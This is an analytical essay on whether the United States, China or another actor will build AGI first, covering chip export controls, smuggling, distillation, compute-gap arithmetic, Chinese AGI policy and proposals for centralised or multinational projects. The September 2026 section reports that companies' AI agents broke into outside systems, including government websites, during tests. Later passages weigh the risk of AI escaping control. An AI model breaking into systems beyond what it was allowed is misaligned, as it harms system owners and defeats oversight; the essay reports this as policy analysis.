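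Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and U.S. officials approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If most of the approved chips were H200s, which have about the same processing power as H100s but more memory, they would supply roughly as much compute as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. But the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so China may have received far fewer.

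### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate draws on two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for undetected cases by assuming that authorities and journalists discover about a quarter of the trade, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of illegal sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gives 700,000.

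Nobody knows the true detection rate, so the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. An engineer in Hangzhou can train a model over the internet on machines in Malaysia, so no chip has to enter China. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia this way. Rented chips supply a quarter of China's AI compute, according to research by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

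American officials have tried to close this route twice in 2026. The trade lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain that May guidance requires a licence for chips going to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. A 19 November rule covers data centres owned by other companies. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this threshold, which works out at about 760 H100s. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

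The November rule applies to the supply of chips and doesn't directly regulate renting them. A data centre could also mislead its supplier about its customers. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let officials license remote access to chips. The Senate had not passed it by early December.

### Do the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

The case for export controls on chips rests mainly on how far Huawei trails Nvidia in total computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that even if Huawei makes four million chips in 2027, a generous estimate, it would produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia, down from 5% in 2025. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports a congressional commission's view that the controls are keeping the Chinese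 military behind.

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to make the chips it used to buy. Chan told Congress that Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese chips had 41% by 2025. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine. Gul (2026) adds in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan trained a strong model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips.

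These facts show that Chinese chips are becoming more useful, but the market shares are weaker evidence of this than they appear. When governments keep the foreign supplier out, a domestic supplier's share rises even if it makes no more chips than before.

Some opponents of the export controls hope that selling more Nvidia chips would take customers away from Huawei. The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet demand, because of the controls on chipmaking tools, and that Beijing can reserve buyers for it. The institute notes that Chinese regulators banned purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip, apparently to promote Chinese alternatives. It is therefore doubtful that American sales would stop China's drive for self-sufficiency.

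Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the medium and long term. The evidence fits this view, which implies that the controls' effect on the race depends on when AGI arrives. China's chip shortage would matter more if AGI arrived before about 2030. Much later, the industry that the controls helped to create might have made up for the shortage.

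### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy some of the results of another company's training. The developer sends a large number of questions and tasks to a stronger model and records its answers, along with the reasoning if the model shows it. The developer then discards the poor answers and trains its own model to give answers like the remaining ones. A model trained on 100,000 good solutions to programming problems becomes better at programming, and the developer avoids most of the cost of producing the solutions itself.

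Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is over distilling a rival's model without permission. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation. Chan says OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, run through many accounts that hid who was behind them. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the US government calls the practice "industrial-scale distillation".

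The House Homeland Security Committee claimed in a November 2026 report that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, had made a similar charge in April, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*.

DeepSeek has denied that R1, its best-known model, learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Its researchers told this to the referees of a paper on R1 that the journal Nature published in September 2025. They accepted that the web pages used in training might have contained some text written by AI.

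Chan takes the campaigns seriously but doesn't think they fully explain China's progress. He argues that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese developers publish. Distillation also requires access to a better model, so it can keep a country close behind the leader but can't get it to AGI first, and it doesn't work on a model that a rival keeps to itself.

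### From compute to months

A simple calculation shows how large a gap the difference in compute would produce on its own. Suppose the follower always has 1/k of the leader's compute, and both countries' training compute grows g-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after T years, when its compute has grown k-fold:

g^T = k, so T = ln k / ln g

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts US compute at five times China's, so k is 5. According to EA Crux Project, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If g is 4, T is 1.61 / 1.39 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months.

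Other published values give longer gaps. Epoch AI's national shares of 72% and 10% make k about 7.2, and Astral Codex Ten puts it at 10. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth in training compute might slow to that rate once developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips.

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese (k) | Gap if g = 2.5 | Gap if g = 4 | Gap if g = 5 |
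|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 7.2 | 26 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months |

Every result is well above the measured gap of seven or eight months. Much of the difference arises because the formula assumes that the follower's methods are as out of date as its models. But a Chinese developer trying to match an eight-month-old American model can use this month's published techniques, so it needs only about half as much compute as the Americans did.

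If efficiency doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor a of about 2.8 a year. If new methods also reach both countries at once, the formula becomes:

T = ln k / (ln g + ln a)

For k = 5 and g = 4, this gives eight months. In that time the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold and its methods become twice as efficient, which together make up the fivefold shortage. For k = 7.2, the result is ten months.

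The calculation doesn't show exactly how much distillation contributes. If k is 5 and methods spread at once, distillation isn't needed to explain the gap. If k is 7.2 and methods don't spread at all, the expected gap is 17 months, and distillation and other causes would have to shorten it by nine or ten months. Since methods spread, but not instantly, a contribution of a few months seems more plausible than either extreme.

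National totals are also only a rough guide to the compute behind any one model. AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI has 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. OpenAI's share is thus about five to ten times DeepSeek's, which is close to the ratio between their countries' totals, but either government could change the balance between the companies by pooling chips.

### Who forecasters expect to be first

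Expert surveys usually cover when AGI will arrive, not which country will build it first. Forecasts on that second question come mainly from individuals and small groups, so they are weaker evidence than a large survey would be.

AI Futures Project forecasts that the United States will stay ahead, with China three to six months behind. It expects a short gap because a project's success depends on how much compute it can concentrate, and both countries divide their chips among many companies. If China concentrated its compute better than the United States, it could catch up or even take the lead.

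Gul sees an advantage in China's many developers, because the country would stay at the frontier even if one or two failed. But spreading scarce chips over dozens of companies is a handicap if the aim is to train one very large model first.

In *Will China win the AI race?*, a collection of academics' answers published by King's College London in late 2025, Starrs answered no. He pointed out that the world's ten most valuable AI firms were all American and that the United States had half of the world's AI compute. Compute is the stronger argument, because market value is a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Chan agrees about compute. He told Congress that the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if compute and AGI were all that mattered.

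The American lead in compute could still shrink. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. Its figures for Europe and the rest of the world would leave the United States with about 69%, 4.6 times China's share. If training compute still grew fourfold a year and methods still spread immediately, China would remain seven to eight months behind.

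## Is China trying to build AGI first?

Several of China's leading AI companies want to build AGI, and one of them, DeepSeek, treats it as its main purpose. The central government is more cautious. Its numerical targets concern how widely people and businesses use AI, its most urgent language is about chips, and it did not explicitly mention AGI in a major national plan until March 2026. There is little public evidence that Beijing has organised a national effort to build AGI before the United States does.

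The popularity of the term "AGI" in China is weak evidence that anyone there plans to build it. Shanghai has an AGI Bar, which jokes that it is "all about bubbles". In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, uses the bar as a warning to people who want to know whether China takes AGI seriously. Qian advises them to ask first what they mean by AGI and whose views they have in mind.

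### The central government

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which is any system that handles many kinds of task. The State Council used it in the 2017 national plan, in a phrase about mathematical models and theory. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that readers at the time could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI.

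In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) sees the same phrase as the start of a long pursuit of AGI. Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, also cites two speeches by Xi Jinping to the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership. In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic lever in global technology competition and urged scientists to explore its "uncharted zones". In April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The speeches show that Xi wants China to lead in AI, but Johnson acknowledges that the 2018 speech didn't use the term AGI, and calls the 2025 speech only a "tacit endorsement" of it.

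Xi takes a different tone with foreign audiences. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

In August 2025, the State Council (2025) issued its "AI Plus" policy, which shows more clearly what officials have to deliver. The targets are more than 70% adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The State Council also promises government funding, long-term investment, and support for new model designs and very large computing clusters. Officials could meet the adoption targets with models far short of AGI.

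According to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the five-year plan of March 2026 is the first major national policy document to refer to AGI explicitly. Qian notes that the plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate subjects, so the older, weaker reading of "AGI" no longer fits well.

However, the plan only commits China to "explore" paths to AGI. Trivium China suggests that Beijing may doubt that making today's models larger is the only route, or may not want to base national strategy on a disputed concept. By contrast, the plan demands "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and several other technologies, and "extraordinary measures" to achieve them. It proposes feasibility studies for the largest computing clusters. AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, where one would expect a national programme's main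 goal.

### Local governments

Cities and provinces started using the term earlier. In 2020, the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new research centre, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which studies "general intelligent agents" with human-like cognitive abilities. In 2023, the city promised to pool computing power, build open datasets and pay for research on large models, partly to find "new paths toward AGI".

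According to Johnson, other places followed. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and helped run a competition with more than 300 teams, some of which could win subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. Shanghai's 2025 programme divides AGI into five fields, including robotics and brain-inspired systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found developers in Wuhan who expect AGI to emerge as AI systems learn from the whole range of human activity.

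These programmes show that the term attracts public money, but much of that money would also support ordinary AI development. High Capacity, the newsletter of Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, argues that Beijing's 2023 measures use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably and don't anticipate a radical change in society. Anhui's condition that winners set up locally also looks more like provinces competing for business than a race with California.

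### The companies

In July 2026, apparent minutes of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread online. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang called AGI the company's "main quest" and planned to put the vast majority of its resources into finding the upper limits of machine intelligence. He thinks the most important unsolved problem is learning. Today's models depend on data that people prepare, and Liang wants models that keep acquiring knowledge on their own.

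The minutes may not be fully reliable. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the remarks only as "widely attributed" to Liang. But a source separately told the South China Morning Post that Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI at an investor meeting, and Liang had spoken publicly of the goal before.

A company can want to build AGI without trying to build it first. Liang expected the United States to keep its lead for now, and ChinaTalk observes that he didn't sound like he was in a hurry. DeepSeek also doesn't appear to be controlled by the state. Its first outside funding round raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), and Liang provided 40% of it himself, according to Momentum Works. There had been speculation that the state's chip investment fund would lead the round.

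Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty in September 2025 and described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Zhipu hosted a summit called AGI-Next with Tsinghua University in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* lists speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks most observers underestimate how seriously Chinese companies take AGI. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he said Moonshot's stated goals are AGI and globalisation. He also said Chinese labs see themselves as "fast followers" that can build on American solutions to the hard problems of security and making AI do what its developers intend. A company with that strategy would expect someone else to reach AGI first.

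Talk of AGI also helps companies raise money. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public. But Chinese academics and state laboratories describe similar routes, which suggests the interest in AGI goes beyond marketing.

### The argument that China is running different races

Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he writes that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

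Efficient models need fewer scarce chips and are cheaper to run, and some of them can work on personal devices. Some American companies use Chinese models, including Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. China can also draw on its factories and its suppliers of batteries, sensors and motors to put AI into physical products. Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone with an assistant that can operate apps for the user.

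Other observers describe similar priorities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson also interviewed, says that Xi sees AI as a way to help a huge number of industries, while Americans respond to each new result by asking whether AGI is close. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Chinese officials focus on getting AI widely used at home, in ways they can monitor and steer. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has argued that China wants to solve practical development problems.

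An article in The Wire China goes further and argues that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of a Chinese AGI to resist regulation. American companies do have a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat, but it could still be real. DeepSeek and Alibaba both say they aim to build AGI.

Chan attributes China's approach partly to government policy and partly to shortages of chips and money. The government might choose differently if it had plenty of both, so his argument explains China's actions better than its goals.

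### The argument that this understates China's ambition

Johnson argues that Beijing treats AGI and practical use as two parts of one strategy, in which wide use brings in revenue and political support, and advanced research gives China control over the most capable systems. The AI Plus policy supports both, but Johnson goes too far when he treats it as evidence that AGI is already a national benchmark, because the policy's numerical targets measure adoption.

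China's spending on robots could also help it build AGI. Many Chinese scientists think AI must interact with the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. One of them, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Zhang Peng's plan begins with a model that understands language, images and the physical world. Developers then put the model in a machine that can act, and the model predicts what its actions will do. The model trains on the results, and the machine tries again.

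If they are right, a subsidy for robots would support a Chinese route to AGI even if the official who approved it only wanted to replace retiring workers. Qian thinks officials probably have the shrinking workforce in mind. Liang disagrees with the theory and expects AI to improve itself first and solve robotics afterwards.

Chinese companies and laboratories may also be doing work that Americans associate with AGI without describing it that way. Many researchers in the United States expect AGI to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the term recursive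 self-improvement. Qian concludes that official language is a poor measure of progress, though she doesn't think the laboratories are hiding their aims. Automating software work helps any AI company, whatever it believes about AGI.

Sheehan says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent fears a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Even if Bessent is right, the danger isn't evidence that Beijing is trying to build such a system. Military demand for AI is better documented. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence. But drones, surveillance and hacking tools can all improve without AGI.

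CNAS considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and described the reality as a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. It found that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. This account fits the evidence better than Chan's flat denial or Johnson's picture of a single state project.

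### Not racing, short of chips or hiding?

A government would publish adoption targets and have public models somewhat behind the American ones whether it had no interest in the race, wanted to race but lacked the chips, or was racing in secret. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at decisions that would differ between them.

Chip imports are the best test so far of whether China is trying to build AGI first. When the US relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible, and lacked only hardware, would have taken every good chip it could get. The limits are strong evidence against an all-out sprint, but weaker evidence against a longer race in which China accepts slower progress now to avoid depending on American suppliers later.

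Chinese AI companies seem to want more computing power than Beijing's policy gives them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad.

A government trying to build AGI quickly could also order its companies to pool their chips. Liang reportedly told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. If Beijing had chosen DeepSeek to lead a national AGI project, it would presumably have given the company priority for chips.

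China would have difficulty supplying a large secret project with enough compute. OpenAI has an estimated 5–10% of the world's advanced compute, and China has about 11%. A secret project as large as OpenAI would therefore need between 45% and 91% of China's total, and companies across the country would notice the shortage. But a secret project could use less compute than OpenAI because it would have no customers to serve, and outsiders might not notice a small project. CNAS recommends that the United States develop a better way to track the inputs to AGI.

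Publishing model weights is weaker evidence against secrecy, because a government could let companies release ordinary models while it kept a better one hidden. Outsiders would learn more from a sudden end to publication. Chinese lab leaders told Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

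A large hidden race is the least likely of the three explanations. Lack of interest and lack of chips are harder to separate, because the lack of chips may have helped cause the lack of interest. Qian suggests that the chip shortage encouraged Chinese researchers to develop theories of AGI in which computing power matters less and factories and robots matter more. If so, a large increase in China's chip supply could change what its researchers and officials want as well as what they can do. The clearest sign of a new policy would be a decision to concentrate chips in one project and drop the limits on imports.

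### After the American cyber models of spring 2026

In the months after American models proved highly capable at cyberattacks, Chinese officials spoke more openly about the dangers of advanced AI and discussed them with the US government, but they didn't announce a race to AGI.

The talks began in May, when Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers had found a security argument for open-weight models, which is that defenders can inspect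 and adapt them.

The strongest warning came in mid-November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, wrote that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting gives little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

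The timing fits a reaction to the new cyber abilities, but Anthropic's public warnings about loss of control and the preparations for the two summits could also explain it. Officials who come to believe that AI could threaten human survival might decide to slow it down, or that China must not come second. The *Qiushi* article didn't call for a slowdown, and by late November Zhipu was saying it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

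## Could another country, a government project or an alliance be first?

An American company will most likely build the first AGI. No third country has enough compute to lead while the United States and China keep developing AI, and the US government has so far left AGI development to American companies. An alliance of democracies would control most of the essential steps in making AI chips, but no group of states is known to have started a joint AGI laboratory.

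### The other countries

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. American cloud companies also own much of that 18%.

The calculation that puts China about ten months behind also gives a rough idea of what this means for smaller countries. A country with 2% of the world's compute has 1/36 of the American total, so its expected delay is

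T = ln 36 / (ln 4 + ln 2.8) ≈ 1.5 years

If every country outside the two leaders pooled its compute, the group would be only about seven months behind. But the formula assumes that each country concentrates its chips as well as the leader does. Dozens of governments would find that hard, and they would also have to take over chips that American companies own.

Five candidates have a serious base to build on:

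| Candidate | Chips | Own models | What it would need in order to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | About 24,000 in JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany | Mistral Large 3 | Much larger training runs, and customers to pay for them |
| United Kingdom | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol | Google DeepMind's, under American ownership | Control of DeepMind without the loss of Google's chips |
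| South Korea | More than 260,000 that Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply | LG's K-EXAONE | One large project in place of several small ones |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 35,000 under a 2025 American licence, with far more planned | Falcon, K2 Think | More American licences, and many more researchers |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 under a similar licence, with far more planned | ALLaM | The same |

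Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, is the EU's best-known AI developer. It sells to customers who want open weights or a European supplier. Mistral trained Large 3, released in December 2025, on about 3,000 Nvidia chips, while OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission wants to help fund several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. One of them could support a training run of roughly the size OpenAI has already completed for Astra.

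Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British scientists could play a large part in building the first AGI, but its owner and most of the data centres it depends on are American. The British government has concentrated on testing other developers' models, through its AI Security Institute, and on expanding public compute for research. If it seized DeepMind, it would get the staff and perhaps some model weights, but it would probably lose access to the chips.

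South Korea has the most organised national programme. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build Korean foundation models, and it dropped two of them the following January. One of the two was from the internet company Naver, whose model reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. The government's target is 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models, so it is aiming to keep up rather than to be first. South Korea's biggest advantage is its memory chips. Its firms could in theory keep their best chips for a Korean project, but they would lose their largest customers, and Korean developers would still need Nvidia's processors.

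The Gulf states have money, energy and land. The Abu Dhabi campus that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025 is planned to reach five gigawatts, enough for 2.5 million chips at two kilowatts each. But the United States decides how many chips may go there, and American companies expect to use much of the campus themselves. The Emirates' own models also depend on foreign work. K2 Think, a reasoning model released in Abu Dhabi in 2025, was built on an Alibaba model. Saudi Arabia follows a similar strategy through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund.

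The remaining countries are further behind. Japan's SoftBank has invested in OpenAI, and Japanese firms matter more as suppliers of chipmaking materials and equipment than as developers of frontier models. Researchers in Canada helped to invent modern AI, but the country's main developer, Cohere, specialises in AI models for business use that run on a few chips. India subsidises access to tens of thousands of chips, and the Indian start-up Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026, designed partly for Indian languages. Russia has skilled programmers and its own large models, including Sberbank's GigaChat, but sanctions make it hard to buy the chips it needs to compete.

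A small country could still lead if its researchers found a method that needed far less compute. They would have to keep the method secret, because a larger rival that learned it could apply it to many more chips. A small country could also get ahead if both leading countries paused for a long time. Demand for national AI has grown since an American access ban in June 2026, but a country that mainly wants a dependable supply can manage with a model well behind the frontier.

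### Would a government take over from the companies?

Private companies have built every leading model so far, and they spend more than a government could easily match. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about 2% of GDP. A government that wanted its own AGI would have to hire, direct or seize the companies, because building a rival from nothing would take too long.

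The first of the 32 recommendations in the *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, so chipmakers would have to fill the project's orders before any without that rating.

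The plan was vague about what the money would buy. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That second standard is close to superintelligence, and a programme that met the first could still be years from reaching it.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project caught on more quickly than the programme itself. In February 2025, Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the same month. That November, President Trump issued an executive order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025).

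The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science. The order requires the Department of Energy to combine federal datasets, supercomputers and AI agents in one platform, and to apply it to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to NETL, one of its laboratories. The order does not mention AGI. It gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version on one problem, if funds were available.

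The commission itself moved on to other subjects, at least in public. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposes a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 and suggests making the most advanced AI chips available abroad only for rent. It also refers to a classified annex for a recommendation on technology competition with China, so outsiders can't tell whether the commission gave up on a state AGI programme or kept arguing for one in secret.

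### The September 2026 accord

By September 2026, the debate in Washington was about whether AI companies should slow down. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. OpenAI pledged to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax".

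On 29 September, however, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page, deliberately light-touch document that sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. It refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

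The president also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In early December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

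Almost two years after the commission's proposal, the government had formally left the development of AI and most of the responsibility for its safety with competing companies. That could change quickly. A serious accident or a sudden Chinese advance would strengthen the case for a takeover, and some people who want one distrust the companies more than they fear China. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs. Gibbons compares the heads of a few AI companies, whose decisions could eventually harm millions of people, to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Nationalisation would take those decisions away from the executives, but it could give them to one president.

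### Should there be one Western project?

The fullest analysis of whether the US should centralise AGI development is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It defines centralisation as the US government merging the existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. Forethought concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, but stresses how uncertain the answer is.

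A single project would remove the pressure on Western companies to cut corners to beat each other. The benefit might be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete and governments can regulate separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project with half of American compute, or 36% of the world's total, would have about four to seven times as much as OpenAI, which has an estimated 5–10%. At the growth rates used above, that equals six to ten months of progress. The gain would come only once, and the merger itself would use up some of the time. Forethought points out that a larger lead could make the race safer, since the leader could slow down near the end and still be ahead.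 But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project, and China might respond by merging its own companies, stealing more or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop and check its work.

A single project could also be either easier or harder to steal from than separate companies. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it would have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies did.

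Forethought opposes a single Western project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its abuses, and no commercial need to sell its best systems. It would also work closely with the government, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. The government could require the project to license its models and submit to outside checks, but Forethought thinks such rules would be fragile. Unlike a company in a competitive market, the project would not lose customers to rivals if it stopped sharing its models, and by then it might be strong enough to ignore the rules.

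Forethought also rejects the claim that rising training costs make centralisation inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government could get what it needs through defence contracts.

Critics have answered that more projects mean more chances of disaster. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of producing an AI that escapes control with catastrophic results, and that the chances are independent. One project carries a 5% risk, and five carry

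1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

On these numbers, a single project would be safer unless haste or bad management raised its own risk above 23%. Real projects use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding projects would raise the risk by less than the formula gives. Forethought's conclusion is still vulnerable to the objection, because it depends on loss of control of AI being fairly unlikely. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledges that a higher figure could reverse its answer.

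Security raises a similar problem, because a thief who wants the weights of an AGI can attack whichever project protects them worst. Forethought replies that the government could impose the same high standards on every company, and more generally that regulating Western competition looks feasible. Events in September 2026 give that view limited support. The leading companies promised to slow down, but the controls they accepted were voluntary, and Congress passed nothing to enforce them.

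Some designs fall between the two extremes. A central body could train the basic models and test their safety, then share them with many companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, a rule could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, and at the growth rates above it rises about elevenfold a year, so the rule would keep rivals within about 11 months of the leader. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either approach matters more than the number of projects. That seems right, because a monopoly and a group of five companies are both dangerous if they are badly supervised.

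### A multinational laboratory

Under some proposals, several states would build AGI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a limit on the compute that anyone else could use for training, and would share the benefits. Yoshua Bengio has instead suggested a network of laboratories in different democracies, so that no single government could take control of them all. Under Nick Bostrom's open investment model, foreigners would buy shares in private AI companies, without needing a common laboratory.

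A joint laboratory for the United States and its allies would add little to American computing power. Even if all of the 18% of computing power outside the United States and China joined the American side, China's calculated delay would grow only from about ten months to eleven. The allies' main contribution would be their part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and the chips depend on Taiwan and South Korea. Those countries could demand a say in the project in return for continued supplies. On their own, they could slow an American AGI by withholding equipment, but they would struggle to build one first.

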